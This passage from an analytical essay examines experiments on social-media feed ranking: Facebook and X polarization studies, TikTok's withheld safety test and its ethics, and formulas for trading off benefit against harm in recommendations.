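(Iyer reports that the chronological feed cut time spent by 73%, which is a misreading. Participants on the usual feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and those on the chronological feed spent 37% more.)

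None of the three changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization or issue positions. Removing reshares made people less well informed about the news, because reshares had brought them reliable stories as well as bad ones. In the third experiment, seven of the eight main estimates for political attitudes were within 0.03 SD of zero. The researchers also made 272 comparisons to look for effects in subgroups, such as very conservative people or those with little political knowledge, and found nothing significant.

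These results count strongly against the idea that Facebook's ranking was quickly making its users more hostile, and that a different order of posts would calm them down by Christmas. They say much less about slow effects. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, which works out at roughly 0.006 SD every three months. Even if Facebook had caused the whole recent rise, and the new feeds had undone three months of it, the experiments were too small to detect the difference. (Facebook cannot have caused the whole rise since 1978, since much of it came before Facebook existed.)

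The changes to the feed may also have offset each other. People on the chronological feed saw far fewer uncivil posts but many more posts from untrustworthy sources. If the first change made them less hostile and the second made them more hostile, their average hostility could have stayed the same.

Nyhan and colleagues offer further explanations. Politics made up only about 7% of what the typical user saw, and people also got political information from television and friends. Persuasion is hard during an election campaign. For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced exposure to like-minded sources, and increasing it might have a larger effect.

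The participants were also unusual. According to Iyer, Facebook advertised the project to 14.6 million users, and 1.3% agreed to take part. The researchers weighted the answers so that the sample resembled Facebook's users as a whole, but weighting can correct only for traits they measured.

### The emergency measures

Facebook was changing its ranking while the experiments ran. Around the election it introduced 63 emergency "break glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud and other inflammatory posts. As a result, the control group in the chronological feed experiment had a different feed in November from the one it started with in September. The published paper did not mention the measures.

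Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimated how much this mattered using Meta's data on views of news links. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March 2021. They argue that the earlier paper may have led readers to believe Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation, when the emergency measures caused a good part of the difference.

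A rough calculation suggests that the measures were responsible for up to about half of the gap between the feeds. The ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, which is the same gap as the 69% in the table, but expressed as a percentage of the chronological feed's total instead of the ranked feed's. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had 59. Without a 24% reduction, it would have had 78, still 22% fewer than the chronological feed. The two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and the measures covered only part of the experiment, so the true share could be quite different. A before-and-after comparison is also weaker evidence than an experiment, although Bagchi and colleagues point out that a surge of false claims after the election would have hidden part of the fall.

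Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Meta has never published the full list of measures with their dates. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them from a leaked congressional memo. One reduced a post's distribution in proportion to how likely Facebook's classifiers rated it to be hate speech or incitement, so a post with a score of 60% lost 60% of its reach. Facebook withdrew this measure in early December and restored it after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. It had dropped a similar demotion of posts about voter fraud on 30 November. Some of the measures were therefore off again for the last weeks of the experiments.

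The researchers who ran the chronological-feed experiment stand by their process and results, according to Jackson. They point out that they had warned against reading as much into the findings as Meta did, and they wrote in their paper that another ranking system might have produced different results.

The emergency measures do not spoil the random assignment, and the experiment correctly measured the difference between a chronological feed and the feed Facebook ran that autumn. But readers wanted to know about the feed Facebook runs in an ordinary year, and the control group did not have that feed. The same problem affects the other two experiments, which removed reshares and like-minded sources from a feed that Facebook had already made calmer.

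### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran the 2023 experiment in which people who switched to X's ranked feed became more conservative on some issues. They did not need X's cooperation because the app lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. They recruited participants through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on an assigned feed for seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people completed the second survey, and 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their feed.

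Before the experiment, 76% of participants (3,759 people) had used the ranked feed and 24% (1,206 people) the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure both the effect of switching the ranking on for people who started with the chronological feed and the effect of switching it off for people who started with the ranked one.

| Outcome (SD) | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
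|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative opinions on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For example, in the group that started on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. The change in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents.

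The size of the effect of switching on is uncertain. With about 600 people per group, the simple formula gives a smallest detectable effect of 0.16 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier answers narrowed the margin of error, but the true effect could still be between 0.04 and 0.21 SD. When an experiment is barely large enough, significant estimates tend to be too large, because smaller ones would not have reached significance. The evidence that switching off had no effect is stronger, because that group was three times as large. The data rule out a change of −0.12 SD, the change expected if switching off simply reversed the effect of switching on.

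To look for the reason, the researchers used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts from both feeds for several hundred participants. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Ranking boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

People who switched to the ranked feed also began to follow more conservative activists. At the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns ranking off still follows the accounts it led them to follow. So if they have spent years on a ranked feed, their chronological feed is a poor guide to what they would have seen without ranking.

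### Can both results be right?

The results from Facebook and X conflict less than they seem to. Facebook's chronological-feed experiment switched ranking off for people who had long been using it, and this did not change their opinions. Switching ranking off on X did not change opinions either. The X experiment also switched ranking on, but nobody has tested this on Facebook, where it would require people who had so far avoided the ranked feed.

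The two teams also asked about different things, though neither found an effect on affective polarization. In a University of St.Gallen summary, the X researchers suggest that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. The main issue measure in the like-minded experiment recorded whether people's positions matched their own ideology. If a feed moves everyone slightly to the right, conservatives score higher on such a measure and liberals score lower, so the average may not change.

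Other differences could matter just as much. X in 2023 was more political than Facebook, had a different owner and had no known emergency measures. The people who had chosen a chronological feed on X may also be easier or harder to influence in ways the survey did not measure. The explanation based on followed accounts fits the evidence well, but the experiment did not test it separately. Researchers could test it by switching the ranking off for one group and also removing the accounts that the group had followed because of it.

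### When everyone's feed changes

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while millions of others kept their usual feeds. When a company launches a new ranking, it changes everyone's feed, and the effect can be quite different because people influence one another.

Suppose a new ranking makes a person 0.02 SD more hostile through what they read. If all their friends get it too, the friends are angrier in their posts and in person, which adds another 0.08 SD, so the total effect after launch is 0.10 SD. A test on one user in a thousand would measure only 0.02 SD, because hardly anyone's friends have the new ranking. In a test on half of all users, half of everyone's friends have it. This makes both groups about 0.04 SD more hostile, so the difference between them is still 0.02 SD. A larger sample doesn't help, because the change also affects the control group through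 their friends.

The chronological-feed researchers mention this problem. Their participants saw posts from friends whose feeds were still ranked, and who had presumably reacted to what they saw there.

The usual remedy is to assign whole groups, such as all the users in a town, so that most of a person's friends get the same feed. This takes many more people, because those in the same town resemble each other. The number needed is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the share of all variation that lies between groups. With groups of 100 and a *ρ* of 0.05, the factor is about 6, so the experiment needs about 106,000 people per side instead of 17,800. A company the size of Meta can run such an experiment, but outsiders with a browser extension cannot, as Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge, because they would have to recruit everyone's friends.

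### What people learn to post

Ranking also affects the people who post. In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that research has focused too much on whether feeds change their readers. When a ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and this gradually changes what is available for anyone to read.

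An experiment that assigns readers to different feeds cannot detect how a ranking change affects what people write. If 1% of users get a feed that favours careful explanations over insults, no politician will rewrite a speech for them. The test measures only the effect of choosing differently from the same supply of posts. After a full launch, insults would reach fewer readers, and some people would stop writing them. Similarly, a ranking that rewards insults can look harmless in a test but fill the platform with them over the two years after launch.

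Holdouts have this weakness too. A person kept on the old ranking for a year still sees posts by people who have spent that year learning what the new ranking promotes. The longer the holdout runs, the less that person's feed resembles the one they would have seen without the change.

Clementson uses this argument to explain how ranking can do serious damage even when experiments find little short-term persuasion. A null result among readers can't confirm this, because we would see one whether ranking changed the supply of posts or did nothing. Evidence has to come from the people who post. For example, a platform could launch a new ranking in a few countries first and compare what people there write with what people write elsewhere. With so few countries, though, one election or scandal could obscure the ranking's effect.

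### When the recommender learns from the experiment

A recommender keeps learning from what users do, including during an experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which this learning may have caused a health campaign to have the opposite of its intended effect.

One of China's largest short-video apps, with over 400 million daily users, asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the app raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. Each of these users got at most one boosted video, in a feed of about 400 videos a day. Luo and colleagues then compared 100,000 people from this group with 100,000 others.

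Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group with the boost, and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group. Users who never opened the app at night showed no difference, as one would expect if the boost caused the increases.

Only 18% of the group with the boost received a sleep video, compared with 2% of the control group, so the effect on those who received one must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that it was a 93% increase in late-night use. That percentage is relative to the average for all users, including the third who were never on the app at night that week. The increase would be smaller relative to what late-night viewers were already watching.

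Their explanation is that the campaign gave the recommender data it had lacked. It had rarely offered celebrity videos to some people who would have liked them, so it had little data on whether they would watch. When the boost put such a video in front of these people, some of them watched, and the system began to serve them more videos of related kinds. After the campaign, games still took up 3.9% more of the feed than in the control group, and anime 2.5% more, while videos about books took up 2.4% less. The more often a category had previously appeared alongside celebrity videos, the more it gained.

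Luo and colleagues could not look inside the recommender, so this evidence is indirect. The videos might instead have worked as advertisements that made people fonder of celebrities or of the app. Against this explanation, time spent on live streams, which the boost did not cover, stayed the same. People also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in nearly every category, whether or not it was related to celebrities. The share of celebrity videos grew most among people who had previously seen a moderate number, as the researchers' theory predicts, but those differences are small enough to be due to chance.

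If they are right, a company that tests a reminder to take a break has to follow users long after the reminder is gone. The test can also affect the control group, because the same model serves both groups and learns from them. What it learns from people with the boost can change the feeds of people without it, which makes the two groups more alike and the measured effect too small. Luo and colleagues think this bias was minor in their experiment because only a tenth of users had the boost.

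The problem can be worse when testing a new ranking. If 1% of users get the new ranking, the shared model still learns almost entirely from people using the old one. After the launch, it will learn from the behaviour that the new ranking produces, which was almost absent from its training data during the test. The company can train a separate model for each group, but a model trained on 1% of users will make worse predictions than one trained on all of them, which may make the new ranking look worse than it is.

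## May a company withhold a safeguard to find out what it costs?

A holdout can show what a change does over many months only because some people go without the change. If the change is a safeguard, those people remain exposed to the risk the company built it to reduce. TikTok ran such a test in 2022, and the test became public in August 2026.

### The TikTok test

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to break up runs of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and loneliness. By early 2022 it had given the new version of its algorithm to 90% of American users. The other 10%, about 15 million people including minors, did not have the safeguard, and TikTok did not tell the public. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed this in an article. *this headline shook me*, by nooneplannedthis, reposts the article in full.

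The main source is a 14-page document that TikTok staff wrote in March 2023, after Businessweek had asked about teenagers' safety. A court has sealed it, so outsiders have only the passages that reporters quote. Staff had reviewed the account of a 16-year-old boy from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok had randomly assigned his account to the control group on 25 January. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* reports that staff examined the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but did not break TikTok's rules, and that almost 10% broke them. Staff wrote that the safeguard "did not take effect on this user by design". *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes them describing the decision as "a delicate balance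 across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics.

The reports do not establish that the missing safeguard caused his death. Nobody has published how much the safeguard reduced such videos for people who had it, so his feed might have been similar with it. The 73% also included videos about break-ups and suicide awareness. About 2,000 people in a group of 15 million Americans would die by suicide each year at the national rate of about 14 per 100,000, so one death cannot show that the control group was at greater risk.

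Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal go further than the quoted passages. In a letter of 19 August (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026), they allege that TikTok withheld the safeguard to learn whether protecting users would hurt its "financial bottom-line", and that it "presumably intentionally" included minors. The quoted passages support the claim that TikTok wanted to measure the effect on use, but they don't show that anyone singled out minors, who would end up in any random sample that did not exclude them. TikTok told Businessweek that the test was routine and checked whether safety changes were working as intended. Both accounts of the purpose can be true, since one test can measure both how a safeguard affects use and whether it works.

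Neither the measured effect on engagement nor the effect on what people saw is public. The senators gave TikTok until 1 September to provide the complete results and every metric it had used. The Next Web's *Two senators give TikTok until 1 September to explain its safety test* points out that their letter had no subpoena power behind it. The day after the deadline, News 12's *Sen. Blumenthal demands answers from TikTok over allegations it disabled safeguards* (2026) reported that TikTok had not publicly responded.

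TikTok has since answered similar allegations in court. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, accuses it of making the app "less safe by design" for the people in such tests. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports that TikTok confirmed some users keep the original version during its tests, but denied that this makes the app less safe for them. TikTok seems to be comparing these users' safety with what it was before the test, while James seems to be comparing it with that of everyone else, who would be safer if the safeguard works. TikTok's defence would fail if it took the safeguard away from people who already had it, and press accounts differ on whether it did. The Next Web writes that TikTok held users on the old version, while Carville writes that it switched the safeguard off.

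### What the comparison is good for

Safeguards can backfire, and without a comparison group a company may not notice. Late-night use of a Chinese video app rose after the app showed users celebrities telling them to go to sleep. Breaking up runs of sad videos could also backfire. A system that cannot distinguish a video glorifying self-harm from one about recovery will hold back both, and a teenager who misses them may start searching for them.

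A safeguard can also do almost nothing. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) reports that in TikTok's own tests, a time-limit tool cut average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Without a test, TikTok could have believed that the tool worked. But testing a safeguard helps users only if the company acts on the result, and the lawsuit that revealed these figures alleges that TikTok never revisited the issue. A project manager had written that the goal was to improve public trust, not to reduce time spent.

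Measuring a safeguard's effect on use isn't wrong in itself, since a company that learns it will lose no users has good reason to keep the safeguard. Still, the size of TikTok's control group is hard to explain by safety alone. Suppose the safeguard halves the share of users who get long runs of distressing videos, from 2% to 1%. By the usual formula, a test needs only about 2,300 people per group to detect that. But if 60% of users open the app on a given day, detecting a fall to 59.94% takes about 10 million people per group, or fewer if the company averages over many days. TikTok may have used 10% for all its holdouts. But if it chose the number for this test, measuring daily users would explain a group of 15 million much better than checking whether the safeguard worked.

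### By the rules of medical research

Medical researchers may assign patients to treatments at random only if experts are uncertain which treatment is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman named this condition clinical equipoise in 1987. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* takes the 90/10 split as a sign that TikTok already expected the change to help. TikTok had reason to expect this, because The Wall Street Journal had tested the app with automated accounts in 2021. One account engaged with posts about depression, and within about 36 minutes 93% of the posts in its feed were sad.

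That result showed a problem with the old feed but didn't establish that the new one solved it, so TikTok may have been unsure whether the safeguard worked. But uncertainty about how the safeguard would affect daily active users doesn't justify withholding it. Equipoise is uncertainty about which treatment is best for the patient, and a hospital may not withhold the better of two drugs to see how it affects revenue. TikTok's uncertainty about whether the safeguard worked would also have shrunk as results arrived, because it could have seen within days whether the safeguard was breaking up runs of sad videos. Yet the test lasted up to a year.

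Patients also have to know the risks and agree to take part. TikTok's users had agreed to its terms of service, but nobody told them which safeguard they lacked. American research rules let an ethics board waive consent when the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable. The second condition may be met, because telling people that they are in the control group might change what they watch. But it is hard to argue that the risk is minimal when the company built the safeguard to prevent a serious harm. The company could at least ask people in advance whether they would join safety tests, without saying which group they would be in.

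New York's allegations about another TikTok tool, Algo Refresh, also involve deception. The tool is supposed to reset a person's recommendations. Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, reports the state's claim that in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of people who turned it on, some of them minors, a version that did nothing. TikTok allegedly wanted to compare time on the app and advertising revenue between groups. A product manager had objected that the feature was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". Patients in a drug trial know they may get a placebo, whereas these users believed they had the different feed they had asked for. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations.

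Research on children normally requires a parent's permission, and the rules limit the risk to a child who stands to gain nothing. TikTok's test would have had trouble meeting either condition. But leaving children out of research can also harm them. For decades, doctors gave children many medicines tested only on adults. Similarly, a safeguard that works for adults may not work for teenagers.

Large drug trials usually have an independent board that checks the results as they come in. In 1989, part of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped early because patients on two heart drugs were dying more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. Doctors had been prescribing those drugs because they believed the drugs saved lives, so the trial is also a good argument for control groups. Nothing public suggests that anyone monitored TikTok's test in this way. Staff reviewed the boy's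 account 13 months after his death, because a journalist had asked. A man who led a trust and safety team at TikTok during the test told Businessweek that he had not known about it.

The analogy with medicine fails in some ways. Withholding a safeguard is harder to defend than withholding a treatment, because TikTok's own ranking chose the videos, while a hospital does not cause the illness it treats. But a drug company must test a new drug before selling it, whereas a platform can change everyone's feed without testing anything. If strict rules applied only to tests, a company could avoid them by launching safeguards untested or by building none. Platforms also run tests constantly, many on details like the colour of a button, and a consent form for each would only teach people to click "agree" without reading.

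### Facebook's emotion experiment and Meyer's defence

The best-known dispute about product experiments began with a test Facebook ran for one week in January 2012, described in Kramer, Guillory and Hancock's *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). The test covered 689,003 users. Facebook hid some of the positive posts by friends from one group and some of the negative posts from another. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effect was only 0.02 standard deviations, and the words people post are an imperfect guide to how they feel.

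Many people were outraged that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking them. The journal that published the study added an expression of concern that the data collection may not have fully met the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, defended this kind of experiment in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). Facebook was already deciding which emotional posts people saw, and nobody knew whether its choices made them happier or sadder. Few would have complained if it had changed the ranking for all its users without studying the effect. Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to condemn a company for comparing A with B but accept it when the company imposes either one on everyone without testing it.

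Meyer, Heck and colleagues later found this pattern in surveys (*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, 2019). In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist and can print it on their badges or hang it on the wall. People rated an experiment comparing the two as less appropriate than choosing either one. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn disagree. They found that people object to a company's experiment no more than to its worst condition (*Critical Condition*, 2020).

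If they are right, people are angry at TikTok mostly about the feed without the safeguard, and that seems reasonable. Meyer's argument is strongest when both options are acceptable and nobody knows which is better, as with the badge and the poster. It is much weaker when the company has good reason to think one option exposes teenagers to a serious risk.

Meyer's argument does expose a weakness in the criticism of TikTok. A rival that never built such a safeguard would have left all its users at risk, yet no senator would have written to it about an experiment. If TikTok would not have launched the safeguard without being able to measure its cost, the test made 90% of users safer and left the rest as they were. But TikTok set that condition itself. It could have given everyone the safeguard, so it can't excuse the test by saying it would otherwise have done less.

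### Safer ways to test

TikTok's staff recommended shrinking the control group to less than 1% and running the test for seven days instead of six to twelve months. They warned that even a group of this size left at least 1.8 million Americans without the update. The table compares some designs for a platform with 150 million users. A "user-week" is one person going without the safeguard for one week.

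| Design | User-weeks without the safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% go without for 26 to 52 weeks | 390–780 million | The risk continues long after the first results |
| Staggered release, a quarter of users each week | 225 million | The comparison ends after three weeks |
| 1% go without for one week | 1.5 million | Misses slow effects |
| Everyone gets one of two versions | 0 | Cannot show whether either is better than nothing |

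Staggered release seems fair, because everyone gets the safeguard soon and chance decides who waits. It makes most sense when engineers have to release a change gradually anyway. If they could release it to everyone at once, staggering it leaves far more people unprotected than a small, short test does.

A one-week test can exaggerate how much watch time a safeguard loses. An early loss may disappear within months, as it did when YouTube demoted trashy videos, so the company might drop a safeguard that would not have reduced watch time in the long run. To measure the lasting effect, the company has to withhold the safeguard from some people for months, and then it matters a great deal who they are and what they might see.

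The former team leader thought that TikTok's control group was much too large, and that the test should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos. Under that plan, everyone would get the safeguard against dangerous content, and a small group of adults would go without it only for milder subjects, such as break-ups. TikTok would learn less about teenagers, although it could still compare two versions of the safeguard among them. Some minors who lied about their age would still end up in the adult group.

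A company can also watch for signs of harm and give the safeguard to anyone in the control group whose feed fills up with distressing videos. TikTok could probably have done this, because a system that breaks up runs of similar videos must be able to detect them. The rule would make the two groups more alike, so the test would underestimate the safeguard's effect. With millions of people in the test, TikTok could have accepted that loss of precision.

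## How are benefit and harm combined in one ranking?

Once a company can estimate how much good and how much damage each item would do to a particular viewer, it still has to turn the two estimates into one order. Suppose the system can show one of four videos:

| Video | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 0.5 |

A might be a gripping clip about an extreme diet and C a pleasant one about baking bread. Engineers have several rules to choose from, and the rules disagree:

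| Rule | Formula | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | Highest value of benefit − λ × harm | A, B or C, depending on λ |
| Cap on harm | Highest benefit among options with harm of at most 0.5 | D |
| Strict priority for safety | Lowest harm, with benefit only breaking ties | C |
| Removal above a threshold | Delete items with harm above 2, then pick the highest benefit | B |
| Launch limit | Any new ranking that raises harm by no more than an agreed margin | Depends on the current ranking |

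### What each rule implies

The weighted penalty is a value model that subtracts harm, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda), from benefit. The weight is the number of units of benefit needed to make up for one unit of harm.

| λ | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 5 | 5.75 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | B |
| 4 | −6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | C |

The choice changes from A to B when λ passes 2/3, and from B to C when it passes 3, but it is never D. Under this rule, enough benefit can outweigh any amount of harm. For example, with λ at 2, a video as harmful as A would beat B if its benefit were above 14.

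A cap prevents that. A stays out of the feed however entertaining it is, as if the viewer had a right not to face more than a certain amount of harm. But harm below the cap doesn't affect the ranking. If the company raises the cap from 0.5 to 1, the system shows B, even though D does half as much harm as B.

With strict priority for safety, no benefit can justify even slightly more harm. Taken literally, this rule makes benefit almost irrelevant, because two predictions of harm are hardly ever exactly equal. A video with a predicted harm of 0.0012 would rank above a far more beneficial one at 0.0013. In practice, engineers would have to treat small differences as ties. If they treat any predicted harm below 0.75 as negligible, C and D tie and D wins on benefit, as it does under a cap. The two rules still differ when every item exceeds the cap, because strict priority shows the least harmful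 item and a cap shows nothing.

A removal threshold works exactly like a cap when the system shows a single video, but not over a whole feed. Ten videos like B, each doing 1 unit of harm, would all pass a threshold of 2 and together do 10 units of harm. A cap of 3 units on the session would let through only three of them. A threshold therefore works better against harm from a single item, such as a post giving a stranger's home address, than against harm from repetition.

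### Why a weight and a cap are not interchangeable

None of the four videos beats another on both benefit and harm. They form a Pareto frontier, the set of options where improving one aim means worsening the other. A cap can select any video on this frontier, but a penalty cannot select D.

D has 1 more unit of benefit than C and 0.5 more units of harm, so a company can prefer D to C only if its λ is at most 2. D has 2 fewer units of benefit than B and 0.5 fewer units of harm, so the company can prefer D to B only if its λ is at least 4. No λ meets both conditions, so D is never the top choice. On a graph of benefit against harm, D sits in a dent below the straight line from C to B. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain that a fixed penalty misses all such points. If the frontier has no dents, each point on it can be reached with some weight, but as *Multi-Objective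 Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) notes, that doesn't tell the company which point to choose.

The system can also do better than D by tossing a coin to choose between B and C. The average benefit is then 6.5 and the average harm 0.5, so viewers get more benefit than from D for the same harm. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) shows that an option can lose to a random mix of others even when no single option beats it, and that the best way to stay within a limit may be to randomise. Mixing fills in the parts of the frontier that curve inward, as *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) points out for neural networks, so every point on the new frontier is optimal for some weight. But B and C tie at λ = 3, so the weight alone doesn't determine how often to show each. With a cap of 0.5 on average harm, the best choice is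 to show each half the time.

Whether the company should toss the coin depends on what the cap is for. If it limits the average harm across all viewers, the coin is better than D. If it protects each viewer from anything worse than 0.5, the coin exceeds it half the time. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) argue in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that pursuing fairness over a period is more natural than enforcing it at every recommendation. That makes sense for a singer, who can get more exposure on Tuesday to make up for too little on Monday, but much less sense for a suicide video, because a harmless feed for the rest of the week doesn't undo the harm.

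A cap also makes it easier to notice when a company relaxes its standards. Raising the cap from 0.5 to 1 openly doubles the permitted harm. Lowering λ from 4 to 2 moves viewers from C to B, which is a bigger change, but Ramirez and colleagues point out that such a change can look like routine tuning. Facebook, for example, once chose a weaker demotion of harmful posts after a stronger one reduced visits. Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements, and accept that a penalty may be better when harm is one consideration among several.

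Engineers can also set the weight λ automatically, using a cap on average harm. The system raises λ when average harm is above the cap and lowers it when harm is below. With a cap of 0.5, λ would rise while the system showed B and fall while it showed C. λ would therefore stay around 3, and the system would show each item about half the time, as with the coin toss.

### Limits checked before a launch

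A launch limit applies to a whole ranking instead of single items. Engineers can build the new ranking however they like but must test it before release. Guardrail metrics are the measures a company wants to protect. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes a rule under which a company launches a change only if the test shows that at least one success metric improves and every guardrail metric is "non-inferior", meaning no worse than before by more than an agreed margin.

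If a company requires only that a test find no significant rise in harm, a test that is too small will pass almost any change. A stricter rule requires the test to show that any rise is smaller than an agreed margin. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the test estimates that harm rose by 0.02, give or take 0.15. The true rise could be as high as 0.17, so the change fails. If a larger test gives the same estimate with an error of 0.05, the rise is at most 0.07 and the change passes.

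Adding guardrails makes it harder to launch any change. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it passes all five only 33% of the time. To compensate, the company has to make each test more sensitive, which usually means including more users.

This rule limits increases from the current level of harm, however high that is. A feed that already shows everyone A can therefore keep doing so. Harm can also rise gradually if each test compares the new ranking only with the last one. Thirty launches that each raise harm by 0.1 would take viewers from B's level of harm to A's without any launch breaking the limit. A company can prevent this by setting the limit at a fixed level of harm.

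Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe a YouTube system that enforces such fixed levels by changing the weights automatically. For a small fraction of requests, it picks two videos at random and places them prominently in the recommendations. It uses people's responses to estimate how different weights would change each measure, then chooses the smallest weights that keep every measure above its minimum. It can repeat this daily. Across 100 past A/B tests, these estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual changes in one of the measures.

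In a live test, the engineers used a version of the ranking model that they knew would lower that measure. It fell by 13.4% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with automatic weights, still more than the 0.8% by which routine retraining typically moves it. The test shows that the method can hold a chosen measure roughly steady, but YouTube describes this one only as "a video property", so it may have nothing to do with harm.

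### Errors in the estimates

So far we have assumed that the numbers for benefit and harm are correct. Real systems use predictions, and each rule fails differently when the predictions are wrong.

A model of harm is well calibrated if, among the posts to which it gives a 10% chance of causing distress, about 10% do cause distress. If a miscalibrated model halves every estimate of harm in the example and λ is 1, A now scores 8 and B scores 7.5, so the system shows A instead of B. With a cap of 0.5, B passes even though its actual harm is twice the limit. If the error stays constant, engineers who tune λ by experiment may correct for it without noticing, since doubling λ cancels the halving. But the error can change when they retrain the model or when teenagers invent new slang for self-harm, and then the λ they tuned earlier no longer corrects for it.

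A model that is accurate on average can also be wrong about particular groups. Suppose cancer patients share jokes about dying that are about as harmful as B, but a classifier gives these posts A's harm score of 4. With λ at 1, their ranking score drops from 7 to 4, below the bread video. Estimates of benefit have the same problem. De Pasquale and colleagues explain that models trained on past behaviour can systematically underestimate how much minority users will value an item. Those users then get worse recommendations and engage less, which widens the original disparity. A ranking that uses the same λ for everyone can therefore still treat groups differently if the errors differ between them.

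Benefit and harm are rarely measured in the same units. A company might measure benefit in minutes watched or points on a survey, and harm as the probability that a post breaks a rule. A change of scale is easy to handle. If engineers switch from a 10-point to a 100-point scale for harm, they can divide λ, the weight on harm, by ten. It is harder to set the weight in the first place, because nobody knows how many pleasant minutes are worth one teenager's relapse into an eating disorder. A company can avoid choosing that number by capping harm instead, but if it puts harassment and dieting content under a single cap, it still has to decide how much to count each one relative to the other.

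Finally, a ranking favors items whose benefit is overestimated or whose harm is underestimated. Suppose there are 1,000 videos like A, and a classifier scores 99% of them correctly but mistakes ten for harmless. With λ at 1, the 990 score 6 and rank below B, which scores 7. The other ten score 10 and fill the top of the feed, so the viewer sees ten harmful videos in a row despite the classifier's 99% accuracy.

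This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) illustrates it with a toy model of a society in which people either cooperate with their contacts or cheat them. A recommender suggests new contacts, and its engagement score is the number of times people replace an old contact with a new one. Among the simple strategies, recommending cheats led to the most engagement, because people kept wanting to replace them. The recommender scored well by causing a problem that people then used it to fix. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement usually left the society worse off than ones trained to promote cooperation, though not always.

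### When recommendations change what people want

A company can put a heavy penalty on harm in its formula and find that it has no effect at all. In the model by Chee and colleagues, where only the items that users pick alone can be harmful, the system maximises clicks minus a penalty for harm:

objective = *p* − λ × (1 − *p*) × *h*

Here *p* is the chance that the user accepts a recommendation, and *h* is the harmful share of what the user picks on their own. The formula rearranges to *p* × (1 + λ*h*) − λ*h*. If tastes are fixed, *h* is a constant and the objective is highest when *p* is highest, whatever λ is, so setting λ to 100 produces the same feed as setting it to 0.

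In the full model, tastes move. Lists of numbers represent the user's tastes and the features of each item, and the user is more likely to choose an item that matches. Each choice then pulls the user's tastes towards the chosen item:

new tastes = β × original tastes + α × chosen item + (1 − α − β) × current tastes

A high α means people's tastes change quickly, and a high β means they keep returning towards their original tastes. Chee and colleagues prove that under certain conditions tastes settle at a stable point, which depends on what the system recommends. They judge each recommender by clicks and harm at that point.

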